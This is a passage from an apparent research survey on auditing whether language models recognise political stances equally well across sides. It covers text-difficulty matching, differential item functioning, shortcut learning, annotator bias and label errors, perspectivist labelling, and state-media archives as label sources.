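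The crossed design needs to be combined with mirrored pairs or a measure of difficulty, because it doesn't make the texts equally hard. If opponents of legal abortion are more sarcastic, for example, recall falls in both of their cells, and the result looks exactly like an effect of which side the text takes.

### Matching texts by difficulty

The most direct measure of a text's difficulty is how often people label it correctly. This requires a gold label from somewhere other than the same readers' votes, or "accuracy" will just mean agreement with the majority. It also takes many readers. If eight out of ten get a text right, the 95% interval for its true rate is about 49% to 94%, so it is more realistic to sort texts into a few broad bands than to match them one by one. The auditor then compares the sides within each band and averages the results, using the same weights w for both sides:

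Adjusted gap = Σ wₖ × (recall on A in band k − recall on B in band k)

If the two bands in the opening example are direct and sarcastic posts, the gap within each band is zero, so the adjusted gap is also zero.

Scoring the features that make a text hard is cheaper. Niu and Zhang (2026), in *SICI*, propose an index for this, the Stance Inference Complexity Index. A model rates each text and target from 0 (easy) to 4 (hard) on seven questions:

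- Target visibility: does the text name the target?
- Scope: is the text mainly about the target?
- Implicitness: does it express its stance indirectly, for example through sarcasm?
- Knowledge: does the reader need background facts?
- Context: does the reader need the rest of the conversation?
- Label ambiguity: could people reasonably dispute the gold label?
- Polarity gap: does the tone point away from the stance?

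The index combines the average rating with the highest one:

SICI = 0.65 × mean / 4 + 0.35 × maximum / 4

The score includes the maximum as well as the average because one serious obstacle can be enough to make a text too hard for a reader. A text rated 4 for implicitness and 0 on everything else scores 0.44, but it would score only 0.14 on the average alone.

Niu and Zhang tested the index on SemEval tweets and on VAST, a dataset covering many topics, with four models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. On texts that take a side, accuracy was 75.5% when the index was below 0.45, 60.5% between 0.45 and 0.70, and 32.3% above that. The models' mistakes on easier tweets were mostly wrong "against" labels, but on the hardest tweets they mostly answered "none". Of the 87 tweets that were "against" their target and scored 0.70 or more, 68 got the label "none". GPT-4o was more accurate overall than GPT-4o mini,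 but it answered "none" more often on tweets scoring between 0.7 and 0.8 (84% compared with 55%).

If one side writes more indirectly, a model with this pattern will label more of its texts neutral, even if the model has no political lean. Better prompting may not help much. On the 187 hardest tweets, none of the prompting, retrieval and debate methods that Niu and Zhang report beat a plain prompt, which scored 58.3%. The models tested are old, and newer ones may classify indirect texts better.

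The index has not been used to compare two sides, and it is too rough to be the only basis for such a comparison. Its correlation with whether a model gets an individual text right is only −0.24, so two texts with the same score can still differ greatly in difficulty. The ratings also come from a model, GPT-4o mini. They agreed fairly well with those of two other models (Krippendorff's α, a measure of agreement, was 0.77), but Niu and Zhang acknowledge that people still need to validate them. If all three models miss the sarcasm in one side's posts, they will rate those posts as easy, and the adjustment will not remove the resulting difference in difficulty.

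### Differential item functioning

Educational testing has a more formal method, which checks questions for differential item functioning (DIF). A question shows DIF when students of equal ability have different chances of answering it correctly depending on their group. For example, a maths problem that depends on the rules of cricket may be harder for students who have never seen the game. Analysts usually find such questions by comparing the answers of students from the two groups who have similar total scores.

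To apply this to stance recognition, an auditor can treat the texts as the questions, and human readers and the model as the two groups. A text may be hard for everyone, which is a property of the text. What matters is whether the model does worse on side B's texts than their difficulty for people would predict. In a simple version,

log-odds of a correct label = reader's skill − text's difficulty − δ

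where log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The term δ applies only when the model reads a text from side B. If δ is zero, the model finds B's texts harder only to the extent that people do.

Suppose people label 90% of A texts and 80% of B texts correctly, while the model scores 92% and 74%. Given the model's 92% on A, the human results predict about 84% on B. About 8 points of the model's 18-point gap are therefore expected from the difficulty of the texts, and the other 10 are specific to the model.

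This calculation depends on the human readers being equally good at reading both sides. More generally, DIF analysis can fail when every item favours the same group. If an exam's language makes every question harder for one group, that group's total scores also fall. Analysts who match students by total score will then compare stronger students from the disadvantaged group with weaker students from the other, so no single question will look unfair.

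The same thing happens if an auditor estimates the difficulty of texts from other models' results. Suppose every model misses an extra 10% of side B's texts because their training data contained little of that side's writing. Those texts will look harder, the adjustment will remove the gap, and the audit will find no bias. In the equation, adding a constant to the difficulty of every B text and subtracting it from δ gives the same predictions, so an auditor can't distinguish harder texts from bias using the models' answers alone.

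To check the quality of TwinViews-13k, Fulay and colleagues had Gemma 2B, a small model, estimate whether each statement was liberal or conservative. On average, it gave the correct side a probability of 81% for left-leaning statements and 65% for right-leaning ones. They reasonably took this as evidence that most statements lean the intended way. But the lower figure for right-leaning statements is equally consistent with those statements being less clear and with Gemma recognising conservative views less well.

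Avoiding circularity requires evidence from outside the models under test. Readers from both camps can provide it, although they may read their own side's texts better. Researchers can also make the same edits to statements about a topic with no political camps, such as whether a chess club should lengthen or shorten its games. If "shorten" is harder than "lengthen" there too, the difficulty probably comes from the wording.

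### Models that skip the text or the target

Matching texts is of little use if a model can get the right answer without properly reading them. In *tWT–WT*, Kaushal, Saha and Ganguly (2021) trained a small model to label tweets about company mergers without giving it the target merger. It scored an F1 of 0.72, the same as a version given the target and close to the human score of 0.74. Very few tweets in the dataset appeared with more than one target, so words such as "blocks" and "approves" were usually enough to predict the label.

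Kaushal and colleagues then added negated targets and paired the same tweet with targets that have different correct answers. After retraining on the new data, the model without the target scored 0.26, barely better than guessing, while the one with the target scored 0.51. Pairing each text with several targets is therefore a good defence against this shortcut, and a crossed design does it automatically. However, a model that does well without the target isn't always relying on the shortcut. *Can We Identify Stance Without Target Arguments?* (2023) shows that some replies make their stance clear without the target, and that models given the target still did poorly on the replies where they needed it.

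A model can also use the target and ignore the text. In their work on debiasing, Yuan and colleagues note that always giving each target's most common stance scores 67% on the SemEval test set, nearly as much as a trained BERT model. (The same strategy scored only 40.1 in section one's comparison with sentiment because that score was averaged target by target.)

This shortcut can look like a large political bias. On the SemEval test set, it means answering "for" on climate change and "against" on atheism, Hillary Clinton, the feminist movement and abortion. Ng and colleagues sorted these stances into left and right. With their sorting, the dataset's counts imply that a program using the shortcut would have a recall of 98% on right-leaning tweets and 45% on left-leaning ones, a 53-point gap, without reading any of them. Auditors can check for the shortcut by giving the model a target without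 a text and seeing which side it guesses.

In *SSR*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2022) built six harder test sets from the SemEval data to expose such shortcuts. BERT scored 69.2 on the original test, 51.7 after they removed tweets with the most telling words, and 42.6 on tweets that mention the target indirectly or not at all. When they reversed the targets, for instance by changing "Hillary Clinton" to "NOT Hillary Clinton", it scored 17.4. A model that ignores the "NOT" gets the reversed version wrong whenever it got the original right, so a good score on the original test leads to a poor one here.

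Another of the six sets contains tweets that three models had misclassified without seeing the target. It was easy for a fourth model of the same type with a different random starting point, which scored 73.9 on it, higher than on the full test. Choosing texts because particular models get them wrong is evidently a poor way to make a test that stays hard.

These were small trained models, but larger prompted models also use shortcuts, such as tone. *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection* found that GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B too often labelled positive texts "for" and negative ones "against". Telling them that tone was misleading made little difference. The paper's remedy is counterfactual calibration, in which a small second model reads the text along with the large model's answer and explanation, then gives a corrected answer. The second model learns from the original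 texts, copies with the same stance but different wording and tone, and copies with the stance reversed.

The paper reports that this reduced bias and improved overall scores. But the two political sides may not have become more equal, because the second model learns to reproduce the gold labels, including any imbalance in them. An auditor would still have to measure recall on each side before and after the correction.

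### Unnatural edits and biased writers

An edited text may keep traces of its original stance. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) examined reviews edited to reverse their sentiment. Models were 78–90% accurate on reviews edited from negative to positive, and 94–98% accurate on the rest. In many of the errors, the models' explanations cited leftover negativity or sarcasm. If all of one side's texts in a stance test were edited versions of the other side's, these traces could create a gap in accuracy between the sides. The auditor should therefore edit in both directions and compare originals with originals and edits with edits.

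The same study found that pairing can bring less statistical benefit than one might expect. DeepSeek got both versions of a review right 87.7% of the time, almost the same as the 87.9% it would have scored if its errors on the two versions were unrelated. Pairs like these would barely reduce noise, so an auditor should try a small sample before relying on pairing to make a test smaller.

A model that writes the pairs can add its own bias. If it writes nuanced statements for the left and crude ones for the right, the right's statements will be easier to recognise, which could hide a real weakness in how well models recognise conservative views. A model can also make the right's statements harder to recognise by writing them in the left's style. One right-leaning TwinViews statement defends parents' freedom to choose early education that fits their "values and preferences", which Fulay and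 colleagues describe as a conservative belief in a style more typical of the left. Using several models as writers helps only if they don't share the same habits, so some pairs should come from people who hold those views.

Human checks can catch many of these problems. For *Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance* (2026), three annotators reviewed 540 model-written revisions of online discussions to see whether they were coherent, followed the instructions and kept the same target. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) reports that annotators found 91% of edits to research papers plausible but only 79% minimal. A stance audit should report such figures separately for each side, because an average can hide a difference between them. If readers find 95% of the left's edited texts plausible but only 80% of the right's, the pairs aren't matched.

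Even well-matched pairs leave out much of what makes real texts hard. Short policy statements contain little sarcasm, few quotations and almost no coded language, so a model could do equally well on both sides of ProbVAA and still misread one side's posts. Testing the same model on both mirrored pairs and real texts is therefore worthwhile. If the model does worse on one side in both tests, the way the real texts were written is unlikely to be the only cause. If the gap appears only in the real texts, that side's texts may be harder for everyone, or the model may have trouble with that side's way of writing. Comparing the model's errors with those of human readers can help show which.

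## Whose reading is correct when people disagree about a text's stance?

A recall gap is only as reliable as the gold labels used to measure it, and the annotators who supply most of those labels often disagree. For *Beyond Polarization* (2026), four graduate students labelled 40 statements as supporting, opposing or neutral towards an item on an agenda, and all four chose the same label for only 15 of them. Adding annotators will fix such disagreements if they are random mistakes, but if they follow the annotators' politics, the choice of annotators can affect which side a model seems to recognise better.

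### Disagreement that better instructions or context can remove

*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) traces disagreement to ambiguous texts, unclear instructions, and annotators who differ in background or make mistakes. The survey cites a finding that annotators were inconsistent about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Many disagreements would therefore occur even if all annotators had the same politics.

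People who disagree about a text's stance often disagree about whether it is neutral or takes a side. In *Beyond Polarization*, agreement was higher on a measure that penalises opposite labels more than neighbouring ones, which suggests that the students rarely read a statement in opposite ways. A clearer definition of "neutral" might settle many of these cases. Another common remedy is to have annotators reconsider their labels. For *TikStance* (2026), a dataset of political conversations on TikTok, three annotators labelled each item, reconsidered the items on which they disagreed, and settled any remaining disagreements by majority vote. This corrects careless mistakes, but not a misreading that all three annotators share.

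*ConStance* (Joseph, Friedland and colleagues, 2017) measured how much stance labels depend on context. Crowd workers labelled 562 tweets about the 2016 US election by whether the author supported Donald Trump or Hillary Clinton. Each tweet appeared in six versions: alone, with part of the author's profile, with the full profile, with two earlier tweets, with two earlier political tweets, or with the party on the author's voter registration. At least three workers labelled each version. Within a version, 82–88% of labels matched the majority, but all six versions had the same majority label for only 43% of the tweets.

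Workers who saw little context often answered "neutral" when the author had a side. In one of the paper's examples, the only clear sign that an author supports Trump is a profile picture of Pepe the frog, a symbol of the American alt-right. Workers who saw the author's party made the opposite mistake and found a side in tweets that showed none, much as party names influenced the Austrian coders. They also agreed with one another more than workers who saw the tweet alone (88% compared with 84%). High agreement doesn't prove that labels are right, because a shared cue can lead everyone to the same mistake.

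*ConStance* tries to recover the author's stance, so it counts "neutral" as an error even if the tweet reveals nothing. In a test of how well a model reads texts, "neutral" would be the correct answer for that tweet. Under either standard, if one side relies more on images and in-group phrases, annotators without context will label more of its posts neutral.

### How far labels follow the annotators' politics

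Luo, Card and Jurafsky (2020), in *Detecting Stance in Media on Global Warming*, collected enough labels to estimate how crowd workers' political party affected their labelling. About 400 workers, who also reported their party, labelled 2,050 statements from US news articles, and each statement received eight labels. The workers decided whether each statement agreed with, disagreed with or was neutral towards the opinion that global warming is a serious concern.

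Different workers labelled different statements, so a simple comparison of Republicans and Democrats could partly reflect which statements they happened to get. Luo and colleagues separated the two with a hierarchical model. For text i and worker j,

ηᵢⱼ = qᵢ + wⱼ

where qᵢ is the text's position on a scale from "disagree" to "agree" and wⱼ is the worker's tendency to answer "agree". Two cut-offs on the scale turn η into probabilities for the three labels. The model assumes that the workers' tendencies follow a normal distribution whose average depends on characteristics such as party. It can therefore estimate the effect of party while allowing people in the same party to differ.

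Republicans were about 1.05 times as likely as other workers to label a statement "agree", with a standard deviation of 0.016. Democrats leaned slightly the other way. Luo and colleagues expected this direction, because someone who doubts global warming may be quicker to see a statement as exaggerating the threat. The effect is small. If other workers chose "agree" for 40% of statements, Republicans would choose it for about 42%. Gender made almost as much difference as party.

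Some statements divided the workers far more than party did. Workers gave "The global warming debate is over" all three labels, and either an activist or a sceptic could have said it. Party might matter more for statements like this one, but the model can't test this because it assigns each worker a single tendency for all texts.

The effect of party also varies by question. For *Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse* (2026), Democrats, Republicans and independents labelled social media comments about COVID-19 vaccines. Their party significantly affected how they classified a comment's subject, but not their judgements about vaccination or regret. Even when classifying subjects, Democrats and Republicans agreed with each other as much as the panel did overall.

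A researcher can test whether a difference between groups is systematic by measuring it twice. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (Sirotkina, 2026) did this with about 82,000 ratings of political images by 5,575 US adults. It split each group in half at random and calculated the gap between groups on every image once with each set of halves. For Democrats and Republicans, the two sets of gaps had a correlation of 0.74, so much of the partisan difference was stable. For men and women, the correlation was only 0.20, so most of the apparent difference was noise.

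The participants rated the images themselves instead of judging which side each image takes, so the partisan effect may be a different size for stance labels. The same check would work on stance labels, but it needs many labels per text. The images had a median of about 65 ratings each, while each global-warming statement had eight labels.

### How uneven label errors create a false gap

Even a model that is equally accurate on both sides can seem uneven if one side's labels contain more errors. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) warns that errors in test labels make a fairness audit unreliable.

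Suppose a test has 1,000 texts from each side and no neutral ones. The model is 90% accurate on both sides. The labels are wrong for 5% of side A's texts and 15% of side B's, and the model's mistakes are unrelated to the annotators'.

| | Truly from A | Truly from B | Labels that match the model's answer | Apparent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as A | 950 | 150 | 855 + 15 = 870 of 1,100 | 79.1% |
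| Recorded as B | 50 | 850 | 5 + 765 = 770 of 900 | 85.6% |

The model seems to recognise B better by 6.5 points. Most of this gap comes from 150 B texts that were mislabelled as A. The model correctly assigns 135 of them to B, but the test counts those answers as errors on A.

The gap reverses if the auditor knows each text's true side, perhaps from the author's party membership, but still scores the answers against the annotators' labels. With true accuracy a and label error e, the apparent accuracy on a side is

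a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e

which gives 86% on A and 78% on B. The mislabelled B texts now lower the score on B. The same model and the same labels thus produce a gap in either direction, depending on how the auditor groups the texts.

Uneven label errors can also hide a real gap. If the model's true accuracy were 91% on A and 85% on B, grouping texts by recorded label would give a measured accuracy of about 81% on both. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) proves a related result about training classifiers. If labels are equally unreliable in every group, a classifier that satisfies equalised odds on the recorded labels also has equal recall on the true ones. If reliability differs between groups, the classifier can appear fair on the recorded labels but be unfair on the true ones.

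The figures change if the model and the annotators misread the same texts. If their errors overlap as much as possible, the model appears 95% accurate on both sides when texts are grouped by true side, because shared mistakes count as correct answers. An auditor therefore needs an independent estimate of the label errors. Experts could provide one by rechecking a random sample from each side with more context than the annotators had. About 200 texts per side would be enough to distinguish error rates of 5% and 15%.

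### Majority votes, balanced panels and readers from the same side

Majority voting, the usual way to settle disagreements, works well when annotators' mistakes are random but badly when the mistakes follow their politics. Suppose left-leaning and right-leaning annotators always interpret a certain kind of post in opposite ways, and 70% of the available annotators lean left. The left-leaning reading becomes the gold label 78% of the time with three annotators per post, and 90% of the time with nine. Hiring more annotators from the same pool reduces random error but makes the larger group's reading even more likely to become the gold label.

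Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, give reasons to doubt that annotator pools represent the public. US workers on Mechanical Turk, a common source of annotators, are younger and whiter than the US population. Many projects also don't limit how many items one person can label, so a few very active workers can dominate a dataset. And an outvoted annotator may understand the text best, for instance because they belong to the community it comes from.

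Recruiting equal numbers from each side prevents one camp from outvoting the other, but posts that divide the camps end in a tie. If the auditor drops these posts, the test keeps only texts that both camps read the same way. If one side's posts cause more ties, the test loses more of that side's difficult texts. The auditor also has to decide who belongs to a side. In the global-warming study, 29% of the workers were independents.

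Another option is to have each side's supporters label that side's texts, since they're more likely to understand its slang and irony. A study of a related task gives this some support. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), readers who were demographically similar to an author were better at identifying the emotions the author had reported. But sharing an author's politics can also make bias harder to notice. In *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026), liberals and conservatives were both worse at detecting bias in statements that matched their own views.

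Own-side labelling has two further problems. The auditor must know which side a text comes from before choosing its readers, but the label is often meant to establish that. And if A's readers are more willing than B's to call a text neutral, the difference will look like uneven recognition by the model. It's safer to have readers from both sides label every text and to record which side each reader is on.

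### Weak and strong perspectivism

Perspectivism starts from keeping those separate labels, because it treats systematic disagreement among annotators as information worth preserving. Sirotkina describes a weak and a strong version, following earlier work by Cabitza and colleagues. Weak perspectivism holds that a correct answer exists and that some annotators come closer to it than others, so it gives the more reliable annotators more weight and produces one label. Strong perspectivism holds that several answers can be valid, so it keeps the full distribution of labels or predicts a separate answer for each group.

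There is a good case for the weak version in stance recognition, because someone who writes about a policy usually supports it, opposes it or has no firm view, and a reader can be wrong about which. If every reading were valid, a model could not misread anyone, and testing whether it recognises both sides equally well would mean little. Weighting annotators can also let a correct minority outweigh a careless majority.

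*ConStance* shows that modelling why annotators disagree can improve a classifier. Its model assumes that each author has a true stance, that each kind of context distorts it in a characteristic way, and that each annotator adds errors. It estimates all three from the labels while training a classifier. Joseph and colleagues tested the classifier on 318 other users, whose stance they had determined from everything available about them. It scored an average F1 of 0.77 on the two sides, compared with 0.71 for the best classifier trained on majority labels.

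Strong perspectivism is more convincing where the text doesn't settle the question. Weighting annotations can't reveal what "The global warming debate is over" means when the speaker is unknown. A single label then mostly records which reading was more common among the annotators, and a model that gives the other reading hasn't clearly made a mistake. Some researchers also want to know how different audiences will understand a message, and for them the distribution of readings is the correct answer. Sirotkina's classifier predicts from an image alone whether Democrats and Republicans will rate it differently. Its accuracy on the harder of the two classes to predict was 69%, and the equivalent figure for liberals and conservatives was 79%.

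Training on a distribution requires only a small change to the usual method. For one text, the loss that training tries to reduce becomes

loss = −Σ p(people choose c) × log p(model chooses c)

summed over the labels c. If 60% of annotators say "against" and 40% say "neutral", the loss is lowest when the model gives those same probabilities. With a majority label, the model would learn to be certain of "against".

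Two experiments applied this idea to stance in news articles, and scores rose in both. *Multi-Perspective Stance Detection* (Muscato, Bushipaka and colleagues, 2024) compared small models trained on one majority label per article with models trained on three copies of each article, each copy with a different annotator's label. When long articles were split into chunks, using three copies raised the F1 of BERT-base from 26.7 to 50.2 and that of RoBERTa-base from 40.5 to 47.5. But the copies also tripled the number of training steps, and the majority-label models scored so low that they may have needed more training.

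*Embracing Diversity* (Muscato, Bushipaka and colleagues, 2025) avoided the copies by training on label distributions. RoBERTa-large's score rose from 57.2 to 61.9. On a test set of only 139 articles, the increase in accuracy amounts to six more correct answers, which could easily be chance. When the labels came from three language models instead of people, the method did not improve RoBERTa-large, whose scores were what a model would get by giving every article the same label.

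Both studies scored the models against majority labels, and the 2025 study removed articles on which all three annotators disagreed. They therefore tested whether minority labels help a model predict the majority, which is closer to weak than to strong perspectivism. Fleisig and colleagues note that this is common in perspectivist research because few measures exist for judging a single answer against many opinions. Neither experiment shows whether the method helps models recognise political sides more equally.

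The two views also lead to different audits. Under weak perspectivism, the auditor estimates the best label for each text and calculates one recall gap. Under strong perspectivism, one distribution for all annotators is not enough, because a 50–50 split could mean that everyone was unsure or that the two camps disagreed completely. The auditor would instead calculate the gap twice, once with labels from A's readers and once with labels from B's. If the model does better on A's texts under both sets of labels, that conclusion doesn't depend on the choice of readers. If the two gaps favour opposite sides, counting votes can't show which is right.

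The distinction will matter little in practice for most texts. When Luo and colleagues compared their method of combining labels with an established one, the two methods gave the same label to about 97% of statements. Weak perspectivism seems the better default for a test of stance recognition, with results on ambiguous texts reported separately for each camp's readers.

### Asking the author

Authors know their own views, so their declarations seem a natural source of gold labels. *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys* (Joseph, Shugars and colleagues, 2021) tested how well such declarations match readers' judgements. The study used 1,372 tweets by 1,129 people who had answered surveys about Trump, masks, lockdowns and COVID-19 vaccines. Five of the researchers labelled the tweets without seeing the survey answers. The comparison treats those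 answers as correct and leaves out tweets that an annotator had no confidence in labelling.

The annotators had nearly perfect recall for people who opposed Trump or supported masks or vaccines. Their recall was lower for people who supported Trump or opposed masks or vaccines, whose tweets they often assigned to the wrong side. The pattern was reversed for precision, as in the worked example with 90% and 70% recall. The table excludes people with neutral survey answers.

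| Target | Label given to the tweet | Survey answers that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | Anti-Trump | About 75% |
| Trump | Pro-Trump | Over 90% |
| Masks | Pro-mask | About 70% |
| Masks | Anti-mask | Over 90% |
| Vaccines | Pro-vaccine | About 70% |
| Vaccines | Anti-vaccine | Over 90% |

The lower figures are partly due to the sample. The researchers drew roughly equal numbers of supporters, opponents and neutral people for each target, whereas 43% of respondents supported vaccines and 14% opposed them. If the sample had matched those proportions, the same reading errors would have made about 12% of the "pro-vaccine" labels wrong instead of 30%.

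The mismatches all lean liberal, but this doesn't prove that the annotators were biased. Some people changed their minds between the survey and the tweet, for example by getting a vaccine they had previously refused. Changed minds can't explain every mismatch, because people's answers to two surveys matched each other more often than their survey answers matched their tweets, even over similar periods. Joseph and colleagues suggest that Twitter's left-leaning culture also influenced which opinions people were willing to express there.

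Recall for neutral people was close to zero on all four targets. The survey's neutral category was broad, including everyone "somewhat likely" to get vaccinated, and people may tweet mainly once they have made up their minds. A model that read every tweet correctly would therefore fail this test on neutral people. It would also seem to favour the liberal side, for the same reasons the annotators did.

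Readers also disagreed about some of these tweets. When both annotators were very confident, they almost always agreed. But neither was very confident about 61% of the lockdown tweets, and agreement on those was poor (Krippendorff's α was 0.40). Many tired parents complained about home-schooling while supporting lockdowns as a health measure. A survey answer can reveal that support even when the parent's tweet doesn't express it.

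*X-stance* (Vamvas and Sennrich, 2020) uses declarations that are much closer to the text. Its dataset has 67,000 comments by candidates in Swiss elections, taken from a voting-advice website where candidates answered political questions with "yes", "rather yes", "rather no" or "no" and could add a comment to explain. The candidate's answer serves as the comment's label, so no annotator has to guess, and the candidate's opinion has little time to change. A small multilingual model scored 76.6 on new answers to questions seen in training, compared with 62.9 for always giving each question's most common answer.

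The dataset covers only politicians who took a position and chose to explain it to voters. It has no neutral label, and it merges "rather yes" with "yes". Vamvas and Sennrich removed comments that were very short or began with a word such as "but", because these didn't make sense alone. That improves the labels but probably excludes many reservations, which are among the hardest comments to classify. Some of the remaining comments may still mislead, since a candidate who answered "rather yes" might write only about their doubts. The dataset also leaves out candidates' personal attributes to protect their privacy, so an auditor can compare "for" with "against" on each question but can't directly compare the comments of left-wing and right-wing candidates.

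A third approach treats a slogan as a declaration of the poster's stance. *StanceNakba Shared Task* (Aldous, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) collected pro-Israel posts by searching for "I stand with Israel", and pro-Palestine posts by searching for "I stand with Palestine" or "I stand with Gaza". Neutral posts came from a general search for Israel together with Palestine or Gaza. The organisers then deleted the slogans, hashtags and emojis, which left 467 English posts per label. The best system reached a macro-F1 of 0.962. The best score on a separate Arabic task with human labels was 0.872.

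The high score probably reflects how the posts were selected more than how well models recognise stance in ordinary posts. People who write "I stand with Israel" are likely to be committed supporters who express their views openly, so the data leave out most supporters who are hesitant or indirect. The labels can also be wrong, because someone may quote the slogan to mock it, and a fiercely partisan post counts as neutral if it came from the general search. One team's trained models reached 0.880, but the general-purpose models it prompted without examples scored only 0.2 to 0.6. Weak prompts may explain part of this difference. The trained models may also have learned what distinguishes the three searches, which is information that a model judging only the post's stance would lack.

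Authors' declarations and readers' labels are therefore most useful together. If the author and readers from both camps agree, the label is safe to use. If readers from both camps agree with each other but not with the author, the text is misleading, and a test shouldn't penalise a model for reading it the way those readers did. If only the author's own camp reads the text as the author meant it, the text may contain a signal that outsiders miss. Such texts are especially valuable for testing whether a model recognises both sides equally well, but majority voting would often mislabel them.

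## Can news archives from rival countries supply the correct labels?

Labelling texts one by one requires many readers from both sides, and few authors declare their position in a form that researchers can use. When two countries are in dispute, their news archives can supply gold labels with less effort. A government-controlled outlet will usually take that government's side, so an auditor can label an article by its publisher without reading it. Labels assigned this way are called provenance labels.

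Russia seized three Ukrainian naval vessels near the Kerch Strait in November 2018. Russian state outlets reported that the vessels had illegally crossed Russia's border. Ukrainian outlets reported that Russian ships had fired on the vessels before seizing them. An auditor could show a model both reports without their sources and ask which side each one supports. With enough pairs like this, the auditor could calculate a recall gap without paying anyone to label the texts.

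Labels based on which country's archive an article came from are often wrong for individual articles, and they can be wrong much more often for one side than for the other. Archives are a good way to find texts from both sides, but people still need to check the labels.

### WorldStateMedia and its control labels

WorldStateMedia, a dataset released in 2026, covers enough countries to make such comparisons possible for many disputes. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) describes it as 118 million articles from state media in 136 countries and 114 languages. The articles come from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two collections of web pages that developers use to train language models. About half are duplicates, and removing these leaves 58 million. A stance test should use the smaller version, or one article could count several times.

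The list of outlets comes from State Media Monitor, a database that assigns each media company one of seven levels based on its funding, ownership and editorial control. Li and colleagues merged the three most controlled levels into "controlled" and the other four into "independent". GPT-3.5 Turbo generated candidate web addresses for the outlets, and people checked them.

The dataset applies the 2025 levels to every article since 2013. In 2025, State Media Monitor moved the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America and Radio Free Europe, from independent to controlled. As a result, 58.3% of the American pages in English count as controlled, including those from years when the database had listed the agency as independent. Even an up-to-date control label describes only the company, not what position an article takes or whether it takes one.

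### Building a test from two archives

The auditor first needs outlets that play a similar role in each country. Li and colleagues' comparison of Russian and Ukrainian media shows how hard this is. They used 269,001 articles from controlled outlets. All of Russia's pages in WorldStateMedia come from such outlets, but 76% of Ukraine's non-English pages come from independent ones, which the comparison leaves out. In English, the comparison had 215,984 Russian articles and 4,066 Ukrainian ones. Four websites (RT, TASS, Sputnik and Russia Beyond) supplied over 99% of the Russian articles, so error bars should account for similarity between articles from the same outlet.

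The next step is to match articles by event and date. Li and colleagues grouped statements from the articles into topics. In English, more than 1,100 of the 1,476 topics contained only Russian statements, on subjects such as Edward Snowden's asylum and the Libyan civil war. Only 55 topics had at least ten statements from each side after February 2022. The two countries' articles in their own languages overlapped much more, with at least ten statements from each side in 197 of 247 topics. Even so, the balance varied widely between topics about Crimea, the peninsula that Russia took from Ukraine in 2014:

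| Topic in Russian- and Ukrainian-language articles | Statements from Russian outlets | Statements from Ukrainian outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Kerch Strait Bridge | 96.0% | 4.0% |
| 2014 referendum on joining Russia | 64.6% | 35.4% |
| 2018 Kerch Strait incident | 52.0% | 48.0% |
| North Crimean Canal | 35.3% | 64.7% |
| Mejlis (the Crimean Tatars' representative body) | 31.9% | 68.1% |

Articles on the same topic may cover different events. A report published on the day of the referendum and an article about its tenth anniversary differ in more than which side they come from. The auditor should therefore also match articles by date, using the publication date rather than the date a crawler saved the page, which can be years later.

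Li and colleagues used language models to extract factual statements and rewrite them so that each one makes sense alone, such as by replacing "he" with a name. They prompted the models to discard opinions, predictions and editorial commentary. That suits a comparison of factual coverage, but a stance test would lose the sentences in which the stance is clearest. Some of the remaining statements still show a side through their wording. For example, a Russian outlet wrote that Crimea "rejoined" Russia, while a Ukrainian outlet wrote that Russia "annexed" it. Others show very little, such as a statement that Refat Chubarov heads the Mejlis and is a member of parliament. A stance test should keep the opinions and use whole passages.

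Readers from both countries then label each passage's stance on a stated target, such as Russia's claim to Crimea, without seeing who published it. If readers from both countries agree, their label replaces the one inferred from the publisher. The auditor should report how many labels changed on each side, because that shows how unreliable the inferred labels were.

The passages also need editing to remove details that reveal the publisher, such as outlet names, bylines and the city at the start of a report. Words like "annexed" have to stay because they express the stance. So does "puppet government", which Ukrainian outlets use for Sergey Aksyonov's Crimean leadership, while Russian outlets give his official title. Readers should then recheck a sample in case the editing also removed the stance.

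Removing names doesn't stop a model from guessing the country from the subject. Li and colleagues studied what distinguishes the two countries' English articles on Crimea with a method that asks yes-or-no questions about an article and updates the probability that it is Russian or Ukrainian. At each step, it picks the question q with the lowest expected entropy, meaning the one likely to leave the least uncertainty about the country c:

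Ĥ(q) = average over likely answers a of [ −Σ p(c | earlier answers, a) × log p(c | earlier answers, a) ]

The method used ten of 19 questions for each article, so random choice would include each question about 53% of the time. It used the question of whether the article described Crimea as part of Russia for 93.9% of articles, and the question of whether the article focused on diplomatic negotiations for 85.7%. The Crimea question is close to a question about stance, but the negotiations question concerns only the subject. A model could use the subject to guess the publisher, and so match the provenance label, without recognising any stance. Running the model with and without the names shows how much they affect its results. Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) ran this check in *Poli-Bias* on the graders in their test of swapped country names, and found only a minor effect on the scores.

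The last step is to balance the test so that both sides have the same number of passages on each topic, with similar dates, lengths and genres. This can make the test much smaller. If 500 passages on a topic split 96% to 4%, only 20 from each side can stay.

### When the publisher's side is not the article's stance

Uneven errors in provenance labels create a false recall gap, as annotators' mistakes do. If 90% of country A's articles support A but only 70% of country B's support B, and the rest are neutral, a model that reads every article correctly will score 20 points higher on recall for A's side than for B's.

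The difference can be much larger in practice. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (Creanga, Dinu and Dinu, 2026) examined the Romanian, Hungarian and English Wikipedia articles on the Battle of Posada, fought in 1330 between Hungary and Wallachia, a principality that later became part of Romania. Gemini 3 Pro classified each of 119 citations by which side's account it supported.

| Wikipedia edition | Citations supporting the Romanian account | Citations supporting the Hungarian account |
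|---|---|---|
| Romanian | 91.1% | 2.2% |
| Hungarian | 23.1% | 25.0% |
| English | 31.8% | 0% |

An auditor who labelled every citation by its edition's country would be right for 91% of the Romanian edition's citations but only 25% of the Hungarian edition's. Measured against those labels, a reader that classified every citation correctly would appear to have a 66-point recall gap.

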